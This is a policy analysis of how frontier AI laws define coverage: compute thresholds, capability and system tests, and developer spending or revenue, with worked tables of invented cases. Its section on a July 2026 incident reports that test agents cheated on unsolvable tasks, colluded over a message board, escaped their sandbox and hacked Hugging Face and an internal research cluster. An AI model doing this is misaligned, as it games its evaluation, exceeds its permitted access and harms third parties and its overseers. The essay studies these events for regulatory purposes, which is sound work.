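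| Mehta's example, best estimate | 3 × 10^26 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 |
| Mehta's example, cautious estimate | 3 × 10^26 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The first two rows are invented examples that show the effect of the formula. The popular agent used a quarter of the large model's training compute but scores more than five times as high. The American threshold of 10^26 operations covers only the large model, whereas a threshold of 10^25 on the new score would cover only the agent.

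Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 employees use inside an AI company. Its reach is low but not negligible, because it can write to software that other products depend on. The company has only partly disclosed what tools the agent can use, so the regulator works with a range of values and takes the upper end, which gives a company that discloses less a higher score. The upper value moves the agent above 5 × 10^25, where the strictest tier begins in the example.

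Mehta designed the score to set safeguards for models that companies use internally, not to decide whom a law covers. A high score would lead to safeguards such as isolating the agent from the network or stopping it from changing other software. The safeguards can also become stricter depending on how thoroughly testers have tried to break the model and how consistently it behaves safely.

The score would be awkward to use as a legal trigger. Because *A* and *R* can't exceed 1, it can never be higher than the training compute. An agent built on a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations scores at most 3 × 10^24, even if it is the most independent and widely used agent in the world. A threshold low enough to cover that agent would also cover the large model under tight control. If *C* is a plain count of operations, the score also underestimates efficiently trained models, as existing thresholds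 do.

A system's score also depends on the rest of the industry. If the most widely deployed system doubles its reach, the popular agent's *R* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score halves, even though the agent is no safer. Mehta wants this because the framework is meant to detect risks building up across many companies. A shifting scale would be much less helpful to a company trying to work out whether a law applies to it.

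Multiplication can also make a dangerous model look harmless. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so it scores close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum value of *R* for highly capable models and recalculate the score whenever a deployment's reach changes. The minimum is sensible, since an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 get around a flaw in its sandbox.

Finally, companies have an incentive to choose low values for *A* and *R*. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning them, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. Banks have similarly understated their own risks, and regulators responded by limiting how far banks' estimates could fall below a standard calculation.

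### More systems than regulators can examine

The ranking of the first two deployments can change quickly, without any new training. If the owner of the large model lets it work without supervision and its autonomy rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its score becomes 2.4 × 10^25, higher than the popular agent's. The relevant event under a system-level law may therefore be a change in a settings file.

Systems change often, and there are far more of them than models. Suppose 50,000 businesses each build one system on the same model and add a tool every three months. A regulator of models would have one product to assess, while a regulator of systems would have 50,000, with 200,000 changes a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the software and its users change.

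Europe handles the large number of AI systems by having providers classify their own, under the supervision of national authorities. This saves the authorities work but relies on the judgement of many small companies. A law could also cover only systems that have, say, permission to spend large sums or run code without approval. Builders would still have to report truthfully when they granted those permissions.

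A more serious objection is that most builders have limited knowledge of the models they use. They rent access to a model and see only its outputs, so they can test how it behaves in their product but cannot examine its weights or learn how its developer trained it. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities would therefore be hard for most builders to meet. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the opposite problem for model providers, which understand the model but not the tools and surroundings that each customer will give it.

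Limiting what a system can do is much easier than searching it for weapons knowledge. A retailer can withhold the password to its payment system without understanding the neural network. Nannini and colleagues want an agent's provider to start by listing all the agent's actions, data and connected systems, and everyone it affects, and to use controls outside the model to limit the agent's access. The provider can do both without the model developer's help. These duties look practical even for small companies, unlike the search for weapons knowledge.

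### Keeping the trigger on the model

Lawmakers could get much of the benefit of a system-level law without defining systems. They could keep the model as the legal trigger and require its developer to assess the systems in which people will use it. Only a few companies train frontier models, and those companies can both inspect the weights and test the model in a scaffold. This proposal is the best reply from defenders of model-level law, and parts of existing law already adopt it.

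The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it requires tests that draw out what a model can do in practice, including with tools and scaffolds. Developers should let the model pursue a goal through many actions instead of only asking it separate questions. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider dangers specific to agents, such as learning while in use or colluding with other AI systems.

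If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and reassess it. Outside evaluators take part in this process, and the developer must leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act in another way. On paper, though, the Code addresses the complaint that a model-level law ignores scaffolds. How much its tests reveal will still depend on details such as the token budget.

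California also addresses the systems that developers run for themselves, which Europe largely does not. Mehta notes that internal tools never meant for sale remain mostly outside formal rules, although companies often use their most capable models internally first. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to review their risk assessments and safeguards before using a frontier model extensively in-house. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight.

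The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers harms that usually require a complete system. One is a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human supervision, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model can't do this without tools, so a developer that takes the definition seriously has to consider tools and permissions, even though the law's trigger is based only on training compute.

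The internal-use rules leave many decisions to the developer. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify which tests to run. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they are thorough.

Companies' own safety frameworks, such as the one behind Anthropic's tests of Fable's filters, fill in some of the detail. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so a promise to test agents before release becomes a legal duty. The company can change that promise without the state's approval, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Mehta reports that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its voluntary safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with plans and risk reports.

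### When someone else builds the system

All these duties fall on the company that trained the model. They work best when that company also builds the system, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a case in which another business builds the system. The business downloads a model with public weights, puts it in a loop using a common software kit and connects it to a live database. The paper argues that the business has fundamentally changed how the model can act, so the legal line between provider and deployer no longer makes sense.

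If a business uses a covered model as an agent to manage its servers, the developer may have tested the model with tools, but it knows nothing about the business's database or who can give the agent orders. The business has done no training, so it does not become a model provider under Europe's one-third rule or a frontier developer under the American laws. Europe's high-risk rules might still apply if the system's purpose were on their list, but managing a company's ordinary servers probably isn't.

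The gap is narrower when the business rents the model, because the developer can monitor requests and suspend the account. But a request to delete old records looks much the same whether the target is a test copy or a hospital's only database. SB 53's rules on internal use don't help, because they cover only a frontier developer's use of its own models.

The developer also has no duties under the frontier laws if its model is below the threshold and no regulator has designated it. Even when a business combines several covered models, each developer may test its own model with realistic tools and never see the others. The laws do not require the business to test the combination.

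## Should the law cover developers instead?

Lawmakers could decide which companies to regulate instead of defining which models or systems are dangerous. Under *entity-based regulation*, the law covers developers based on traits such as their revenue or research spending, and the duties can apply to anything those developers do with AI. American regulators already supervise the biggest banks more closely than others, whatever products they sell.

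### The case for regulating the firm

The fullest case for applying this approach to frontier AI is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published in July 2025. It begins with the sources of a model's capability. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better when it had more time to think, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the vetoed bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

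They think a good technical definition of a dangerous model is hard to write, and they expect any such definition to become outdated quickly. It would have to settle whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy. It would also have to settle whether the law covers a new model trained below the threshold if its developer used a more efficient design invented by a covered model. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a company would have good reason to prefer the answer that kept it outside the law.

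A law could instead name a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people. But this would reward developers for not looking for that property, since they would then be less likely to find it.

The rest of the argument concerns risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might create a danger by combining a skilled agent that has no secret information about biological weapons with a weak model that has some. When a developer uses a model internally, for example to trade on the financial markets, the risk similarly depends partly on the company's staff and its other software.

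Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drug makers. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators have to watch the whole bank. A widely used AI service is more like the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer has to keep responding.

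These risks are a good reason to give developers company-wide duties, but they don't show what should trigger those duties. A law could cover any company that has trained one very large model, then regulate that company's security, hiring and internal use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would bring many of the benefits they want and could be a sensible step towards their own proposal. Their case for a different trigger therefore rests mainly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

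### A threshold of $1 billion

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing or training broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much this year. Because plans count, the law would cover a new company with a $3 billion research budget from its first year, before it had finished a model or sold anything.

A $1 billion spending threshold would still impose every duty on a company that spends $1.01 billion and none on one that spends $990 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or use two tests and cover either companies that meet both or companies that meet at least one.

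A developer might disguise its size by, for example, dividing $1.5 billion of research spending equally among three subsidiaries. Banking regulators already look for common control in such cases, and labour and bankruptcy law have their own ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such trick to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

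A spending trigger would solve the problem that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. Much of Anthropic's computing spending goes to serving customers, but the total is so large that the trigger would almost certainly cover the company, however little computation it used to train each Claude model.

Lawmakers may need to update a spending threshold more often than Ball and Ramakrishnan expect. They expect the leading companies, including their spending, to change far more slowly than models do, but Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Even if the same few companies stay at the frontier for years, a fixed threshold will soon cover many companies far behind them if their competitors' budgets grow at anything like this rate.

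A company-level law also doesn't have to say when a model counts as new. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of its models, and report big decisions in between. A model that learns a little every week is hard to cover with a law about releases, but under a company-level law the developer would describe the changes in its next report.

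### The California Report's objection

Three weeks earlier, the working group that Newsom convened after his veto had reached nearly the opposite view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". A test of company size could miss small companies, which can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by conventional measures such as head count. The same test could cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

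Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids part of this criticism. The working group warned against customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, and spending on frontier research isn't one of them. A carmaker with 200,000 employees and a small AI team would fall well below the $1 billion threshold. The group also accepts company thresholds in other fields and cites the extra scrutiny that American banks face once they have $250 billion in assets. But a spending trigger could miss a company like DeepSeek if it can build a strong model on a small budget.

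Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law for large developers may not be enough, but it will still be necessary because the most advanced models will have risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict rules on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

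The two sides partly disagree about what a frontier law is for. A spending trigger suits a law about the most advanced models, where the risks are least understood and the biggest companies are likely to encounter them first. It suits a law against weapons misuse much less well, because a criminal may be able to get useful instructions from a cheap model.

DeepSeek is an equally awkward example for defenders of compute thresholds, because its latest models were below California's threshold when the state enacted SB 53, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Bommasani and colleagues also advised against using training compute alone. Besides the problems of better algorithms and inference compute, they point out that training compute doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how many people adopt it. They think that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an easy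 first screen.

The group would choose the measure to suit the law's purpose. Revenue or head count makes sense for sparing start-ups, test results for preventing misuse, and the number of users for preventing widespread disruption. The group also considers how early a developer can know the value of each measure, how easy that value is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it.

Research spending does fairly well on these practical questions. A company sets its budget before it trains anything, and auditors already check its accounts. Deciding which spending counts is harder. A company that also designs chips could count some AI engineers' salaries as chip design spending and stay below $1 billion. Planned spending is also harder to audit than past spending. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, the working group warns that many companies may do nothing to comply if they alone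 decide whether a rule applies to them.

### What the "and" in SB 53 excludes

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer if it carries out a training run above 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as *large* and have the heaviest duties. The working group had warned about customary measures such as revenue, but SB 53 never selects a company by revenue alone. The table applies the law to five invented companies and compares it with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger.

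| Company | Revenue last year | Largest training run | Spending on frontier AI | Duties under SB 53 | Covered by the $1 billion trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $20 billion | 3 × 10^26 | $15 billion | All | Yes |
| Efficient laboratory | $20 billion | 8 × 10^25 | $15 billion | None | Yes |
| Rich start-up | None | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Light | Yes |
| Low-budget developer | $50 million | 5 × 10^24 | $200 million | None | No |
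| Agent builder | $3 billion | None | $1.5 billion, all on scaffolds | None | Probably not |

The efficient laboratory may have the best models of the five, but it has no duties under SB 53 because it falls below the compute threshold, regardless of its revenue. One training run above 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer. Even then, the law would not require a report when it released its smaller models.

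The rich start-up passes the compute test but has no revenue, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report before deploying a frontier model. Only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to address internal use. If the start-up uses its model only for its own research, it doesn't have to publish the pre-deployment report either. A company with a very capable model and nothing for sale therefore has the fewest duties, although internal use is one of the risks that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to propose regulating companies.

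The legislature chose to treat smaller companies more lightly. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited the frameworks to large developers and required a less demanding report from the others. Revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford to comply, but a start-up with little revenue that spends $2 billion on research can probably afford it too. The revenue test also responds slowly to growth. If a frontier developer's revenue rises from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer only in 2029.

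If lawmakers replaced the "and" with "or", the heaviest duties would apply to both the efficient laboratory and the rich start-up, but also to every supermarket chain with more than $500 million in revenue. A test based on spending on frontier research would cover both AI companies but not the supermarkets.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence of how well its coverage works. An early test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake.

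OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so the revenue test did not exclude it. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Even when the law covers the right company, the state may learn nothing about a serious failure if the reporting duty is too narrow. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

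*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice published in November, just over a year after the law passed, still treats which companies to cover as a choice for California to make. It counts this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. So if the law leaves out a capable developer, the state also loses evidence that could show whether the law should cover more companies.

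Officials have since proposed covering more companies. Newsom's November recommendations include baseline safety standards for all AI developers (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills focused on frontier AI. One of them, AB 1, would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would also lower the threshold for models to 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold would cover the efficient laboratory from the table but not the low-budget developer.

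The other bill, SB 27, comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. It would cap the share of computing power that a *very large frontier developer* may use for frontier AI research, and would require the developer to wait before using a new model in that research. A developer qualifies if it has both spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

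In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and have advised one of its sponsors, but worry that it may apply to too few developers. By their reading, only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion spending threshold. A company with a $3 billion research budget could move $2.2 billion of the work to smaller models and report only $800 million. As better algorithms make small models more useful, the company would give up less by doing this. A spending test that counts only research on large models has the same weakness as a compute threshold.

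### When other companies do the work

Developer-level rules work best while the developer controls its models. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model. Suppose a small firm spends $2 million removing a downloaded model's refusals and improving its hacking skills. That spending is far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, and the firm's revenue is far too low to trigger SB 53's heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues consider it essential to deal with such modified models. They suggest that lawmakers may want different duties for the original developer and the firm that modifies the model, but they don't say what those duties should be.

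The original developer can't supervise copies on other people's computers, and may not know how many people use them. An entity-based law could instead require the developer to test, before publishing the weights, how easily others could remove the safeguards or add dangerous skills. The duty would fall on a company that has the money and expertise to do the tests and can still decide to keep the weights private. This requirement wouldn't help if the original developer was below the law's threshold, and it would be hard to enforce against a company abroad.

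The agent builder in the table avoids both triggers. SB 53 applies only to companies that train frontier models (A&O Shearman, *California adopts landmark AI law*), and the agent builder trains no models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would probably exclude it too, because their sample wording counts only activity intended to "develop or train" advanced models, and writing a scaffold is hard to describe as either. That exclusion is odd, because their argument for regulating companies starts from the capability that scaffolds and inference compute add. Lawmakers could correct the omission by counting spending on advanced AI systems as well as models. The agent builder's $1.5 billion would then be enough to bring it under the law.

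A smaller company that builds agents would still fall outside the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that, at least for the foreseeable future, frontier developers or companies acting for them will build and control most of the widely used systems. If they are right, few important agents will come from companies the law doesn't cover.

But a strict law for large developers could push work towards smaller companies. Lifland and colleagues point out that under SB 27, start-ups could use frontier companies' models for AI research without the waiting period, and this use would not count towards those companies' limits. Their main worry is that the results would then reach the frontier companies. Tests of common control would not prevent this, because the start-ups could be truly independent. The law could treat research that a covered developer commissions from others as the developer's own, but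 a start-up could still publish its results for every frontier company to use.

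## Which definitions would cover the cases that worry regulators?

Every definition considered so far leaves something out. Applying them all to the same cases helps show which omissions matter. One case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California has sued OpenAI.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because it wanted to measure their full skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated machines without internet access.

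According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to message one another and then to reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of one research cluster. An alarm there on 19 July led staff to the cause, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later.

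Two investigators from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments.

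The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

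The investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the later takeover of the research cluster. METR also used AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read much of the material. The earlier warnings were also mostly outside the investigation's scope. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

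Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, attributed roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The setting also mattered. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions.

### The lawsuit

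California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. It alleges that OpenAI officials told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing, then held back the details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state argues that poor security made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

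OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

A state can bring nuisance and unfair-practices claims after an incident without first settling whether a frontier model was involved, because those claims don't depend on how much computation went into a model. A frontier law should give the state information earlier, but California's did not do so in July.

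### Did the compute threshold cause the gap?

The public evidence does not confirm the claim by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reported by IT之家, that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left the incident outside regulation. OpenAI describes the internal model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but "scale" could mean the number of weights or training compute, and OpenAI's account gives no compute figure for either model. The internal model may therefore have been above or below the threshold.

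The reporting duty would probably not have applied at any threshold, because the agents injured nobody and did not cause damage on the scale the law defines as catastrophic.

California's law has another category that might have applied, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and KQED describes it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. A lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But METR found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so it would be difficult to show that the incident fell into this category even if the model were far above 10^26.

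The threshold could have mattered for California's rules on internal use, which did not apply to the internal model if it was below 10^26. If it was above, the rules applied but did not prevent the incident. McCandlish may therefore be right about the model's legal status, but a lower threshold would not by itself have produced an incident report. The changes California's governor announced in November include wider incident reporting, which would address that problem more directly.

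### Five triggers and six cases

The comparison below uses these triggers:

- **10^26 FLOP:** a general-purpose model that took more than this to train, as in California.
- **10^25 FLOP:** the European test, in which developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below it.
- **Capability:** a general-purpose model at least as good as the best one of twelve months earlier.
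- **System:** a system with at least two of three features, namely that it acts without advance approval, has tools that can change things outside its own workspace, and has over a million users.
- **Developer:** a company that trains AI models and had more than $500 million in revenue last year.

The system test is invented, since no frontier law contains one. The developer test uses California's revenue figure but leaves out the compute condition that California attaches to it.

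The near-frontier Chinese model is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released with public weights. The small firm has twelve employees and uses Kimi K3, without changing its weights, in an agent that manages customers' servers. The old model belongs to an established laboratory, which now uses it only in a popular chatbot without tools.

| Case | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Capability | System | Developer |
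|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Unclear (compute undisclosed) | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Leading 2026 model trained below 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Kimi K3 | Unclear (compute uncertain) | Unclear (compute uncertain) | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Small firm's agent | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
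| Biological model, 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Two-year-old model, 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The only case that the 10^26 threshold clearly covers is the old model, which regulators have had the longest time to study.

The EU AI Act probably covers GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind OpenAI's agents, because it was on the market. The other model did most of the damage, but the Act excludes it because it was used only for research and had not reached the market. An American law with a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations and no such exclusion would very likely have covered both.

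A capability test would also cover these cases, provided developers had to test internal models as well as the ones they sell. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already pointed to models capable of such an attack. But the benchmarks did not indicate that a model would use this skill to cheat on a test.

Whether the system test covers this case depends on whether the law counts the access OpenAI meant to give the agents or the access they obtained. Under the intended access, they had autonomy but no outside tools or users, so they met one of the three conditions. In practice, they could change things on other companies' servers, so they met two. A regulator who relied on OpenAI's description of its test would have left the system out until it escaped. Testing the finished product would not have helped much either,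 since the model was far less likely to attack anything when it ran inside ChatGPT's normal scaffold.

**The leading model below 10^26.** Kaplan did not name the models, but Vladimir Nesov guesses in the thread on backslashN's post that Claude Opus 5 may be one of them. The exact figure hardly matters for the European test, because a model above 10^25 is presumed to qualify and one below it still has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. The system test covers the model when Anthropic sells it as a coding agent with tools, autonomy and many users. Anthropic's revenue determines the entry in the last column.

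**Kimi K3.** A rough idea of its training compute comes from its predecessor. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in 2025, used about 32 billion weights per fragment of text and learned from 15.5 trillion fragments. The usual approximation gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Kimi K3 would need more than three times as much training compute to pass 10^25 FLOP, which is quite possible for a newer and stronger model, and about 34 times as much to pass 10^26, which seems less likely. If it is below 10^25, the Commission could still designate it, but only by finding its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so being near the frontier may not be enough.

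The capability test is easier. The best Chinese models with public weights trail the leaders by months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to a perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2. That benchmark covers only software, so a regulator would need a broader set of tests to confirm the result. The regulator could run them without Moonshot's help, because anyone can download the weights.

Because Kimi K3's weights are public, the system test can't be applied until somebody builds a system with it. One person might use the model to translate letters, and another might give it control of a power company's computers. The revenue test depends on Moonshot's sales in the previous year, not on the model. If Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had released Kimi K3 instead, Alibaba's revenue would have been enough to meet the test.

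**The small firm's agent.** The firm has trained no models, so it has no duties under either compute threshold. If the Commission designated Kimi K3, the duties would fall on Moonshot. A law could apply the capability test to models, which would again make Moonshot responsible, or to finished agents, which could cover the firm. In the second case, the result might depend on the token budget, as it did in AISI's simulated network attack. The system test covers the agent, despite its few users, because it acts without approval and can change customers' servers.

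None of the five triggers would cover the biological model if a university laboratory or young company trained it. The capability and compute tests apply to general-purpose models, and a model that writes DNA sequences for a scientist lacks tools, autonomy and a large number of users. Its developer would also earn too little to meet the revenue test. A big drug maker that trained the same model would meet that test, so coverage would depend on who owned the model rather than on whether it could help design a virus.

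The old model's training compute can't fall, so a fixed threshold covers it for as long as it exists. Under the European test it is presumed to qualify, but its developer could present poor benchmark results and ask for an exemption. A developer might make that case for GPT-4.5, which is more than 40 points below Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index, far more than one year's progress. The chatbot has over a million users but neither of the other two features, so the system test doesn't cover it.

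### Answers that depend on compute figures

The table's answers for OpenAI's agents at 10^26 and for Kimi K3 at both thresholds could change if the companies disclosed their training compute. The answer for the leading model at 10^26 depends on a figure that Anthropic disclosed voluntarily and that no outsider has been required to confirm.

The examples of the biological model and the old model specify their compute, but a regulator facing a real model might have to work from an estimate. Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models fell to about a quarter of its original value after Anthropic's disclosure. If an estimate of 2 × 10^26 for the old model were too high by the same factor, the model would really have taken only about 5 × 10^25. The 10^26 threshold would then miss the old model, its one clear success.

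Disclosure would not settle everything, because companies can count training compute differently. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when Europe drafted its law. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning, which can use a lot of computation that regulatory frameworks often leave out. If Moonshot used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K3 and another 4 × 10^24 to generate data for it, the total would exceed 10^25 only when data generation was counted.

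The capability, system and developer tests avoid this problem but require other private information. Outsiders can test Kimi K3, but they could not have tested OpenAI's internal model without the company's permission.

### What combinations cover

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to complement compute thresholds with other measures. How well that works depends on which measures the law combines and whether it requires all of them or any one of them. The next table lists only the cases that a combination clearly covers.

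| Combination | Cases clearly covered | Main over-inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 *and* $500 million in revenue | Old model | Ageing models from big companies |
| Capability *and* $500 million in revenue | OpenAI's agents, leading model | Very little |
| 10^26 *or* capability | OpenAI's agents, leading model, Kimi K3, old model | Every ageing model above 10^26 |
| Capability *or* system | OpenAI's agents, leading model, Kimi K3, small firm's agent | Ordinary business agents |
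| Capability *or* system *or* a biological threshold | All except the old model | Ordinary business agents and harmless biological research |

The definition in the first row, which is close to the one California uses for its heaviest duties, does not cover the leading model despite Anthropic's revenue. Replacing compute with capability, as in the second row, brings that model in and adds almost no systems that don't need oversight, but a company with low sales could release a dangerous model without any duties.

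California's SB 27 covers a developer only if it meets a $1 billion spending test and has trained a model that meets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The spending figure includes computing and staff pay, according to Lifland and colleagues. The definition would very likely cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and therefore the first two cases, because it applies to developers rather than individual models. It would cover few companies that don't need oversight. But it would miss the small firm and the biological laboratory, and probably any company that reached the frontier as cheaply as DeepSeek has.

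A rough example shows what a compute threshold adds to a capability test. Suppose 200 models exceed 10^25 FLOP, which is within Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028. Suppose also that 20 of them are within a year of the best model in capability, and that 5 other models reach the same level with less than 10^25 FLOP.

- With "10^25 *and* capability", the law covers 20 models and misses 5 capable ones.
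- With "10^25 *or* capability", it covers 205 models, of which 180 are more than a year behind.
- With capability alone, it covers the right 25, but someone has to find the 5 that no compute record points to.

In the third version, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP could serve as an easy-to-apply first filter. Over-inclusion would then mean a short test for each of the other models above 10^24, a group larger than the 180 because the threshold is lower. Fixed tests for dangerous skills could keep the riskiest older models covered.

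The biological model needs its own threshold. Biden's order set one at 10^23 operations. Raising it to 5 × 10^23 would exempt training runs that cost less than $500,000, at one dollar per 10^18 operations, and still cover the model in the table, which would cost about $1 million. The higher threshold would spare many university projects but could miss a smaller model with the same dangerous skill. Lawmakers could narrow the group further by covering only models trained on data from dangerous viruses, though a regulator would then have to inspect the training data.

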